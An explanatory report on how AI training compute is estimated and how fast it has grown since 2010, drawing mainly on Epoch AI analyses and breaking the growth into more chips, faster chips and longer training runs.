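# How more chips and faster chips drive the growth of AI training compute

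## What is training compute, and how is it calculated?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A modern model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. The computer runs an example through the model, measures how far the output was from the right one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Researchers count this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The Transformer of 2017, the design behind today's language models, took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP (a seven followed by 18 zeros) to train, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than five million times as much.

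Researchers track training compute because models trained with more of it generally perform better. Lawmakers have begun to use it too. According to *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, EU rules presume that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of reaching that level.

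Many of the public figures for training compute come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose database covers more than 3,200 machine-learning systems from 1950 onwards. A large share of these figures are estimates, because developers often don't report training compute in their papers.

Developers train language models in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of data. Post-training then adapts the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills, such as coding. One post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones.

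### Chips, clusters and number formats

Developers train AI models on AI chips, which are processors built for machine learning or suited to it. The main kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as NVIDIA's H100, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A chip's speed is the number of floating-point operations it performs per second (FLOP/s). FLOP is an amount and FLOP/s is a rate, like kilometres and kilometres per hour, although many documents write "FLOPS" for both.

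A chip's speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits it uses to store each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second. NVIDIA's specification sheet lists a peak of 67 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 in FP32. NVIDIA's benchmark notes for Llama 3.1 list 989 trillion for BF16 and 1,979 trillion for FP8. The specification sheet lists twice as much for BF16 and FP8, marked with an asterisk, because those figures assume sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the numbers that are zero. Using the starred figures to estimate the compute of an ordinary training run overstates the result by a factor of two.

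Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods guide for its database, counts an operation as one FLOP in any of these formats, so an 8-bit multiplication adds as much to a model's training compute as a 32-bit one.

A single H100, running at the average speed of Meta's chips, would have needed about 3,000 years to train Llama 3.1 405B. Developers therefore connect thousands of chips into a cluster. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, describes one in which each rack holds 16 H100s, 192 racks form a pod of 3,072 chips, and eight pods in one data-centre building make up a cluster of about 24,000. The 405B model used up to 16,384 of these chips. The chips have to synchronise after every training step, so if one fails, the whole job may have to restart.

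Clusters often contain different chips, so analysts measure their computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. According to NVIDIA, an H100 has three times the FP16 throughput of its predecessor, the A100, so 3,000 A100s count as roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents. The unit is also convenient for measuring the compute stock, the total computing power of all AI chips installed worldwide.

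### The compute identity

Four numbers determine the training compute of a run:

> training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30–50%. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory, which has sped up more slowly than processors, and for results from other chips to cross the network. Some calculations also don't divide evenly across all parts of a chip.

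For similar reasons, a faster number format rarely speeds up training by as much as it raises peak speed. On 2,304 H100s, NVIDIA measured 54% utilisation for Llama 3.1 405B in BF16 and 39% in FP8. FP8 doubled the peak speed, but training became only about 1.4 times as fast.

Multiplying the first two factors gives the cluster's speed at full capacity, in FLOP/s. In this report, *effective compute* means this product. For the 16,384 H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B, it is 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Many forecasters instead use "effective compute" to mean training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, which let a developer reach the same result with fewer operations. That quantity is called *algorithm-adjusted compute* here.

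Training compute is a product, so increases in its factors multiply. A developer that doubles its number of chips and switches to chips twice as fast has four times the effective compute. If its training runs also last 50% longer at the same utilisation, its training compute rises sixfold.

### Counting the operations

Researchers estimate training compute in two ways. They either count the operations that the model's design requires or calculate from the chips used and how long they ran. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) took both methods from an earlier analysis by OpenAI. The European Commission (2025) calls them the architecture-based and hardware-based approaches in its guidelines for AI developers.

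For a dense language model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, the operation count reduces to a short rule:

> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six comes from the two passes in a training step. The forward pass produces the model's prediction and uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass works out how to change the model. For every layer, it computes how the error depends on the layer's parameters and, separately, on the layer's input. Each calculation takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so together they add 4 FLOP per parameter. If developers train on the same data more than once, every repetition counts toward the total.

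Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens, and then by six, gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives for pre-training.

The rule is approximate and can give a total that is too high or too low. It leaves out part of the compute used for attention, the step in which a Transformer relates each token to others in the text. A fuller formula from NVIDIA includes it and gives 2.65 trillion FLOP per token for Llama 3.1 405B, compared with 2.43 trillion under the simple rule. That raises the total by about 9%, to 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule underestimates more for long texts, because the compute for attention grows with the square of their length. Meta trained on sequences of up to 128,000 tokens in the last part of the run.

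The rule instead overestimates training compute for the original Transformer, which had 213 million parameters and trained on 7.5 billion tokens. It gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸. The rule counts arithmetic for every parameter, but about 62 million of them were in lookup tables that turn words into lists of numbers, and looking up an entry takes no arithmetic. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, these tables hold too small a share of the parameters to matter.

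Mixture-of-experts models consist partly of separate sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so the count should include only the active parameters. Totals can also differ by a factor of two, because some researchers count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while chip makers and Epoch AI count it as two.

### Working from chips and time

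The second method multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran to get chip-time, then applies the compute identity. It requires no knowledge of the model's design. Epoch AI demonstrates it with Image GPT, a 2020 OpenAI model. OpenAI wrote that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an older NVIDIA chip with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s in FP16. Multiplying the V100-days by 86,400 seconds per day, the peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 30% gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI did not say which number format it used. Epoch AI assumed FP16 because OpenAI was a major company, and such companies had reason to choose the faster format in 2020.

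Llama 3.1 405B requires less guesswork. Meta's paper gives 16,384 H100s, the BF16 format and, for the main configuration, 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 41% of the peak. The duration of 72 days comes from Epoch AI's analysis of how far training could grow by 2030. Meta's paper also mentions 54 days, but that is only the part of pre-training over which the team counted breakdowns. Running at peak speed for 72 days, the 16,384 chips would have performed 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations. At 40% utilisation, the total is 4.0 × 10²⁵. Matching Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ exactly would require 38% utilisation.

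Downtime can account for the difference. The 41% figure covers only the time the chips were training, but the job stopped 466 times in those 54 days. Meta reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. Deducting up to a tenth puts the chip-time estimate between 3.6 and 4.0 × 10²⁵, a range that includes the figure from the operation count.

Meta's model card provides another check. The copy on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model, or 78 days on 16,384 chips. At 40% utilisation, that is 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The extra hours may include post-training or lost work, but the card does not break them down.

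| Method | Inputs for Llama 3.1 405B | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Operation count including attention | 2.65 trillion FLOP per token, 15.6 trillion tokens | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips and days, at 40% utilisation | 16,384 H100s, 72 days | 4.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours, at 40% utilisation | 30.84 million H100-hours | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |

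The highest result is only about 16% above the lowest, but the results are less independent than they look. Engineers calculate utilisation by dividing the model's operation count by the number of operations the chips could have done at peak speed, so Meta's 41% already depends on an operation count. The comparison does confirm that the published figures for chips, days and tokens are consistent with each other.

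### How far off the estimates can be

When a developer publishes the number of parameters and training tokens, the operation count is usually accurate to within some tens of per cent, as the two Transformer examples suggest. The chip-time method has a similar error if utilisation is the only unknown. For example, if the true utilisation is between 30% and 50%, a guess of 40% is wrong by at most a third. Epoch AI applied both methods to a few models with enough information, and the results differed by no more than a factor of 1.7. It prefers the operation count where possible because developers seldom publish their utilisation. For its later breakdown of compute growth, Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

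Errors grow quickly once other inputs are missing. Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three labels, each representing a 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, and covers cases where utilisation is the main assumption. "Likely" means within a factor of 10. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained for a week on one V100, but its paper does not report the number format or whether training used the chip's specialised matrix circuits, and this alone could change the estimate by a factor of 4. "Speculative" means within a factor of 31.

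GPT-4 is in the last group because the figures for its hardware and training duration come from secondhand reports. Epoch AI's central estimate is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Taken literally, the label means the true figure could be anywhere from 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a range that extends far below and far above the EU threshold. The EU expects much more precise estimates from developers, who have access to their own records. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the EU permits an error of 30%.

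If a developer discloses neither the chips and training time nor the size of the model and its data, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then uses the curves to estimate how much compute a typical model would need to reach the unknown model's scores. It checks the curves against results held back from the fitting and adds any evidence about the developer's hardware. The method overestimates compute when a developer has better algorithms or data, because the same score then takes less compute. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by comparing only models of similar efficiency. It also warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, since the reasoning would be circular.

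### Which operations count

Training compute normally refers to the compute used in the final training run, which produces the released model. Researchers leave out earlier versions and failed attempts because developers rarely publish the compute these used, as Epoch AI explained in 2022. The final run is also what someone would need to repeat to reproduce the model. The figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, for example, excludes the series of small models that Meta first trained, with budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, to decide how large the final model should be.

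Each of those runs was tiny by comparison, but a company's experiments add up. In March 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu concluded that final training runs account for a minority of spending on research and development compute. Their analysis, listed on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, drew on the stock-market listings of two AI developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A model's training compute is therefore a poor guide to how much computing its developer needs.

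Reinforcement learning makes it harder to decide what counts as training compute, because the model generates much of its own training material and that takes compute too. In an early case, the Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, most of the training compute went into simulated games. Epoch AI left both out of its trend for frontier models because they distorted it. According to PPC Land, the European Commission requires developers of general-purpose models to count synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) along with pre-training. Epoch AI records fine-tuning in a separate column, so the same model can have two correct totals.

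### Growth factors and doubling times

Analysts express growth in compute either as a growth factor, the number by which a quantity multiplies in one year, or as a doubling time. For a growth factor *g*, with ln as the natural logarithm:

> doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln *g*

Annual growth of 2.5x gives a doubling time of 9.1 months, 4x gives 6 months, and 5x gives 5.2 months. A study of over 500 AI supercomputers, quoted by Human Progress, found that computing performance grew 2.5x a year through more and better chips. This is growth in effective compute, so it leaves out any change in how long training runs last. The 4x and 5x figures describe training compute itself. Epoch AI used 4x a year in its projection to 2030, and its current figure for frontier language models since 2020 is 5x. The annual growth factor equals 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time in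 months.

Doubling times can make two trends look closer than they are. The doubling times for 4x and 5x annual growth differ by less than a month, but after five years, compute has grown by a factor of about 1,000 at 4x and about 3,100 at 5x.

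## How fast has training compute grown?

Since 2010, the compute used to train leading AI models has grown roughly 4x to 5x a year, doubling every five to six months. Published estimates range from about 2x to more than 11x a year, mainly because researchers studied different models and years.

Studies of compute growth use much the same basic method. Researchers plot each model's training compute against its publication date on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies compute by ten. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and its slope gives the growth factor. To see how much the result depends on particular models, they draw a new sample from the same models about a thousand times, with some models appearing more than once and others not at all, and refit the line each time. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval.

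Errors in compute estimates affect the growth rate less than they affect the figure for a single model, because the total growth is so large. Epoch AI estimated a ten-billion-fold increase between 2010 and 2022. If every recent estimate in a 14-year dataset were three times too high and the oldest ones were right, the annual growth factor would be only about 8% too high. Over six years, the same error would make it about 20% too high.

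### OpenAI's 2018 estimate

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published an early estimate, on which many later analyses relied, in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). They looked at about 15 models released from 2012 onwards and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months. Their chart began with AlexNet, an image classifier that ran on two GPUs for five to six days and took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind released in October 2017, took about 300,000 times as much. Over the same period, Moore's law, which the authors treated as a doubling every two years, would have given an increase of only 7x. (Some older articles cite a doubling time of 3.5 months. That was the post's first wording, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes.)

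A 3.4-month doubling time is equivalent to growth of 11.5x a year, which OpenAI rounded to 10x. Amodei and Hernandez attribute most of the growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most results in their chart used one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, the large ones used 10 to 100. After that, new training methods and faster connections between chips let researchers use far more.

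OpenAI selected well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and disclosed enough to estimate it, aiming to get each estimate right within a factor of two or three. In 2019, it added older models going back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years up to 2012, close to Moore's law. OpenAI did not claim that the faster trend after 2012 would last, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop soon.

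### Three eras

In 2022, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues repeated the analysis for Epoch AI with 123 models published between 1952 and 2022. Each model had advanced the state of the art and also had more than 1,000 citations, historical importance or an important practical use. They divided this period into three eras.

| Period | Models in the fit | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
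| 1952 to 2010 | 19, of all sizes | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) | 1.5x |
| 2010 to 2022 | 72 regular-scale models | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3x |
| September 2015 to 2022 | 16 large-scale models | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3x |

The change around 2010 coincides with the rise of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Many accounts date that rise to AlexNet in 2012, but starting the second period then instead of in 2010 barely changes the doubling time for all models, from 5.6 to 5.7 months.

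The third era is more debatable. It starts with the first version of AlphaGo in late 2015, when large companies began to spend far more on a few flagship models than earlier trends suggested. These models used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as others released around the same time. Sevilla and colleagues first picked them out by eye, then looked for a statistical rule to reproduce that selection. The rule counts a model as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models published within two years of it. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 adds 12 models and raises the doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact cut-off. A dozen or so models, including OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, could reasonably go in either group.

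It is also uncertain whether the large-scale models really grew more slowly. There were few of them, and the authors thought the difference might be noise. They suggested other causes: the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building very large computing systems, limited budgets, and large models that companies had not disclosed.

### Why the 2018 figure was too fast

Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated compute in the same ways as OpenAI, so the gap between OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months and their 5.7 months had to come from the choice of models, the dates or the way of fitting the trend. They refitted their own data for OpenAI's period, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, in December 2017. With 31 models, about twice as many as OpenAI had, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months. The gap therefore came mainly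 from the dates rather than OpenAI's small sample, because OpenAI had measured five years of unusually fast growth that did not continue.

In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Alex Lyzhov found that compute for the largest training run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas a 3.4-month doubling time would have produced more than ten doublings. He estimated that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in May 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

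Epoch AI considered two explanations. Either a single trend slowed after 2017, or OpenAI's chart mixed regular-scale and large-scale models. The doubling time for regular-scale models was similar before AlphaZero (4.5 months) and after it (4.2 months). But the seven large-scale models released between late 2015 and the end of 2017 had a doubling time of 3.0 months. They were also at the end of OpenAI's chart, where unusually high points steepen a fitted line the most. Once researchers added several more years of data, these models were in the middle and no longer made the line steeper.

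Sevilla and colleagues preferred the second explanation, and their results support it. With all models included, the doubling time was 3.7 months up to AlphaZero and 4.5 months afterwards, yet 5.7 months for the whole period. Growth over the whole period can be slower than in both parts only if the two fitted lines don't meet. The first line ends at about 10²¹ FLOP, and the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, some 20 times lower. A few very large runs had probably pulled up the end of the first line, since typical models did not suddenly start using less compute in December 2017.

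Epoch AI concluded that forecasts based on the 2018 figure had overstated the rate of doubling by roughly a factor of two. The effect on total compute is much larger. Over five years, compute grows about 200,000-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months, and about 1,500-fold if it doubles every 5.7 months.

### The 2024 update

By May 2024, the database had 333 compute estimates for notable models published since 2010, up from 98 two years earlier. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI used these estimates to update the trend and found that training compute had grown by 4.1x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. Since the previous analysis in February 2022, it had grown by 4.4x a year, which suggests that the trend had held, although the interval for such a short period was 1.5x to 11.8x.

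Notable models vary widely in training compute. In May 2024, for instance, the group gained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and GenCast, a Google DeepMind weather model that used about 46,000 times less. The average trend across the group is therefore a poor guide to the trend among models that use the most compute.

Sevilla and Roldán therefore fitted a separate trend for frontier models, which they defined as those among the ten largest by training compute when released. The training compute of these models had grown by 5.3x a year since 2010, with an interval of 4.9x to 5.7x. Every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 gave growth between 5.15x and 5.44x a year. But the 2022 rule for large-scale models would have given 3.7x a year on the same data.

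The update also estimated that the training compute of the largest models grew by 5.3x a year at OpenAI, 4.9x at Google DeepMind and 7.1x at Meta. The intervals are wide, and OpenAI's runs from 2.5x to 10.2x. Counting only OpenAI's main GPT models would give 10.9x, but that estimate is based on only five models.

### Has growth slowed or sped up?

A single straight line assumes that the growth factor never changed. Epoch AI compared it with three alternatives:

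- A kinked line, which changes slope once.
- A broken line, which can change slope and also jump up or down at the same point.
- A hyperbolic curve, in which growth itself keeps accelerating, so that compute would become infinite at a finite date if the curve continued.

A more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well, so a close fit proves little. Sevilla and Roldán mainly relied on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which corrects for this:

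> BIC = *k* × ln *n* − 2 × ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable values in the curve, *n* is the number of models, and *L* measures how probable the data would be if the curve were right. A lower score is better, and by convention a gap of more than ten counts as very strong evidence. As a second check, they used cross-validation, which means fitting the curve to nine tenths of the models, measuring how well it predicts the remaining tenth, and repeating this for each tenth.

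For all notable models, the single line had the best BIC score, at 1,352, followed by the hyperbolic curve at 1,355, the kinked line at 1,358 and the broken line at 1,361. This is weak evidence for steady growth, because the kinked line did better than the single one in 42% of the redrawn samples and the hyperbolic curve had a slightly lower cross-validation error. The data therefore don't rule out an acceleration, but the interval for the kink, which runs from 2013 to 2023, is too wide to show when one would have happened.

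The result for frontier models is much clearer and suggests a slowdown. The table shows growth after the change of slope, or since 2010 for the single line. It includes results with and without AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, which used far more compute than any other model of their time, according to Epoch AI's estimates as of 2024.

| Fit to frontier models | Growth with AlphaGo | BIC | Growth without AlphaGo | BIC |
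|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 5.3x | 239 | 5.3x | 222 |
| Kinked line | 3.3x | 201 | 4.2x | 202 |
| Broken line | 4.4x | 195 | 4.8x | 203 |
| Hyperbolic curve | not applicable | 276 | not applicable | 262 |

BIC scores can be compared only within a column, because each column covers a different set of models. In both columns, a trend with a change around 2018 fits much better than a single line, and the hyperbolic curve fits worst. Cross-validation is less decisive. Without the AlphaGo models, adding a kink reduces the prediction error only from 0.53 to 0.51.

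The AlphaGo models affect the kinked line so much because they came out in 2017, just before the change of slope. They raise the point where the line's two halves meet, so the second half starts higher and rises more gently to reach the models of 2024. The two models affect a broken line less because its halves don't have to meet.

Sevilla and Roldán preferred the kinked line fitted without the AlphaGo models, which gives growth of 4.2x a year after 2018, with an interval of 3.6x to 4.9x. They considered the two programs poor examples of modern machine learning because they relied on simulated games. Their argument is reasonable, but excluding the programs is a judgement, and it accounts for the whole difference between 3.3x and 4.2x.

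Epoch AI's more recent table of notable models, which runs to September 2025, lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10²⁰. The AlphaGo Zero figure is more than 200 times smaller than the one implied by OpenAI's comparison with AlexNet, and Epoch AI doesn't explain the change next to the table. If the new values are right, both programs were ordinary members of the top ten, so leaving them out matters less and there is no longer much reason to do it.

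The slowdown remains even without them. In the same table, the largest model before AlphaGo Zero is Google's translation system GNMT, from September 2016, with 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is 14,000 times as much as AlexNet used four years earlier, which means compute doubled every 3.5 months, almost exactly OpenAI's rate. Over the next 3.7 years, up to GPT-3, the record rose about 47-fold, or only 2.9x a year.

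Why growth slowed is unclear. Epoch AI suggested that early experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to get. Epoch AI was not confident in this explanation.

### Language models

Training compute at first grew much faster for language models than for the rest of the field. Between June 2017, when Google researchers published the Transformer, and May 2024, compute for notable language models grew by 9.5x a year, according to Epoch AI.

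Much of that growth came from language models catching up with larger models. OpenAI's first GPT model, GPT-1, took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in June 2018, hundreds of times less than GNMT had used two years before. Two years later, GPT-3 took about 17,000 times as much as GPT-1. By then, language models were among the largest models of any kind, so developers could no longer make such jumps just by matching the compute that others already used. GPT-4, released in March 2023, almost three years after GPT-3, took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3.

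Epoch AI fitted a kinked line to the ten largest language models at each date and found that the slope changed in mid-2020, around the release of GPT-3. Training compute grew an estimated 5.0x a year after that, with an interval of 3.1x to 7.3x. A broken line fits about equally well and gives 6.7x a year, so the evidence from 2024 is compatible with growth somewhat above 5x.

### Checking the trend against GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

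Epoch AI tested whether the growth factor could predict later models. It started from GPT-3 and calculated how much training compute the largest models should have used when GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra came out. These were the two largest models for which it had estimates in May 2024.

> predicted compute = GPT-3's compute × (growth factor)^(years since GPT-3)

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and came out at the end of May 2020. GPT-4 followed 2.8 years later. At 4x a year, compute should have grown by a factor of 4^2.8, or about 48, which gives 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows the same calculation for both models and for other growth factors, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

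| Model | 3x a year | 4x a year | 5x a year | 7x a year | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, after 2.8 years | 0.65 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 7.0 | 2 |
| Gemini Ultra, after 3.5 years | 1.4 | 3.8 | 8.4 | 27 | 5 |

Both estimates fall between the predictions for 4x and 5x. They imply that compute grew about 4.5x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and 4.3x a year from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra.

This test is weaker than it appears because the growth factors came from data that ran to May 2024 and included both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. A forecaster in June 2020 would not have had data on those models. Using only the data available then, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models, which is why the table includes 3x and 7x. The forecast for GPT-4 would have ranged from 0.65 to 7.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of about 11, and the forecast for Gemini Ultra would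 have spanned a factor of 19. The estimates for both models fall within these ranges, but the ranges are so wide that a miss was unlikely. The estimate for GPT-4 is also highly uncertain.

So the test shows that growth stayed within the range that earlier data suggested, but not that anyone could have chosen 4x or 5x in advance.

### The current figure

In 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. The central estimate is the same as in 2024, but the interval is about half as wide. *Trends in AI*, Epoch AI's regularly updated dashboard, tracks the five largest language models at each date, while the 2024 analysis used the ten largest.

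Training compute for the wider group of notable models has grown at a similar pace. For 428 models published between 2010 and September 2025, Epoch AI's results table gives growth of 4.7x a year, with an interval of 4.3x to 5.2x, although the summary at the top of the page gives 4.4x. The fitted line accounts for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. The rest reflects differences in compute between models published at the same time.

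According to Epoch AI, the training compute trend line for the top five language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5x a year, that takes 5.7 years. Over the same period, compute would grow about 2,800-fold at 4x a year and about 28,000-fold at 6x a year. Even the narrower interval therefore leaves a tenfold range in total growth since 2020.

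## How much of the growth comes from more chips and how much from faster chips?

Since 2018, more chips have accounted for about 40% of the growth in frontier models' training compute, longer training runs for about 33% and faster chips for about 27%, according to Epoch AI. Leaving out training time, the split between more and faster chips is roughly 60 to 40. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found an even split for the largest AI supercomputers. The two analyses give similar growth rates for the number of chips and differ mainly on how fast chips have improved.

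### Epoch AI's breakdown

Epoch AI started with the frontier models in its database, meaning those that were among the ten largest when released. It removed models published before 2018, because growth settled at 4x to 5x a year around then. It also removed models fine-tuned from an earlier one, because they are less informative about how pre-training has grown. That left 63 models.

The breakdown requires the number of chips, the peak speed of one chip and the training time for each model. Epoch AI used the chip's peak speed for the number format in which the developer trained the model. Where it didn't know the format, it assumed 16-bit numbers on the chip's specialised matrix circuits if the chip had them.

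Epoch AI then fitted a separate trend to each factor:

> ln(factor) = *a* + *b* × year

Here *b* is the slope of the line, and the annual growth factor is e^*b*. For the number of chips, a slope of 0.525 means growth of 1.69x a year. The table gives the median across 500 redrawn samples of the models, with an 80% interval from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Quantity | Growth per year | 80% interval |
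|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x |
| Product of the three, for models with all three figures | 4.27x | 3.58x to 4.93x |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17x | 3.74x to 4.62x |

Chip speed jumps whenever developers move to a new generation of chips, so a smooth line may not fit it well. Epoch AI also fitted a series of flat steps, and the annual growth between the first step and the last did not differ significantly from the slope of the smooth line.

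### Why the factors multiply to less than the total

The three growth factors multiply to about 3.65x a year (1.69 × 1.41 × 1.53), well short of the 4.17x that Epoch AI measured directly. Over six years, that gap would compound to a factor of 2.2.

The gap comes from missing data. Developers may disclose which chips they used but not how many, or how many but not for how long, so each trend line is fitted to a different set of models. If all three lines were fitted to the same models, their slopes would add up exactly to the slope for the product, because least-squares fitting preserves sums. Epoch AI therefore multiplied the three figures for each model that had all of them and fitted a line to the products. This line showed growth of 4.27x a year, which was not statistically significantly different from 4.17x.

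The agreement is partly built in, because Epoch AI calculated training compute for some models in the database from the chips and the training time. The product also leaves out utilisation, for which Epoch AI had too few estimates and found only a slight upward trend.

### From growth factors to shares

The annual increases of 69%, 41% and 53% add up to 163%, but together they raise compute by 265%. The rest comes from the factors multiplying each other, and there is no obvious way to assign it to any one of them. Logarithms avoid this problem because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Each factor's share is its logarithm divided by that sum:

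> share of chip quantity = ln 1.69 ÷ (ln 1.69 + ln 1.41 + ln 1.53) = 0.525 ÷ 1.294 = 41%

The same calculation works with doublings per year, which are easier to picture.

| Factor | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Doublings per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 0.525 | 0.76 | 41% |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.41x | 0.344 | 0.50 | 27% |
| Training time | 1.53x | 0.425 | 0.61 | 33% |
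| All three | 3.65x | 1.294 | 1.87 | 100% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. At these rates, the number of chips in a frontier training run doubles every 16 months, training time every 20 months and chip speed every two years. Epoch AI calculates the shares in each redrawn sample and takes the median, which gives 40% for chip quantity instead of 41%.

The intervals for chip quantity and training time overlap heavily, so either could be the largest factor. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* therefore says only that quantity has "likely" been the most significant. With the other factors at their medians, chip quantity would account for 35% of the growth at the bottom of its interval and 46% at the top. The evidence that quantity contributed more than chip speed is stronger, since those two intervals don't overlap.

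### Changing the sample

Epoch AI repeated the analysis with the 5, 10 and 15 largest models at each date. The growth factors and shares stayed fairly stable, and none of the differences were statistically significant. The largest change was in the top-five sample, where chip quantity accounted for 48% of the growth instead of 40%. Developers of the very largest models may have relied more on adding chips, but the difference could also be noise.

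Starting the analysis in 2017 or 2019 instead of 2018 also gave similar results overall. The main exception was chip speed, which grew 1.6x a year from 2017, compared with 1.4x from 2018. If the other two factors grew at the rates measured from 2018, faster chips would account for 33% of the growth instead of 27%.

One likely reason is that number formats changed around that time. For models published before late June 2017 with no stated format, Epoch AI assumed FP32 unless the chip had matrix circuits for 16-bit numbers. Including those models lowers the start of the line and makes it steeper. The share of growth from faster chips therefore depends on whether the period includes the move to 16-bit training.

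### The comparison with supercomputers

The hardware's total computing power is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed. In Epoch AI's breakdown, it grew about 2.4x a year (1.69 × 1.41). Pilz and colleagues measured the same quantity in AI supercomputers, whether or not anyone used them for a large training run. Their 57 systems were each among the world's ten fastest in 16-bit arithmetic when they started operating, between 2019 and early 2025. Performance grew 2.5x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4x to 2.7x.

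The totals are close, but the factors differ. In the supercomputers, chip quantity and performance per chip each grew 1.6x a year.

| | Frontier training runs | Leading AI supercomputers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x (1.50x to 1.91x) | 1.6x (1.5x to 1.8x) |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.41x (1.36x to 1.48x) | 1.6x (1.5x to 1.7x) |
| Computing power | 2.4x | 2.5x (2.4x to 2.7x) |

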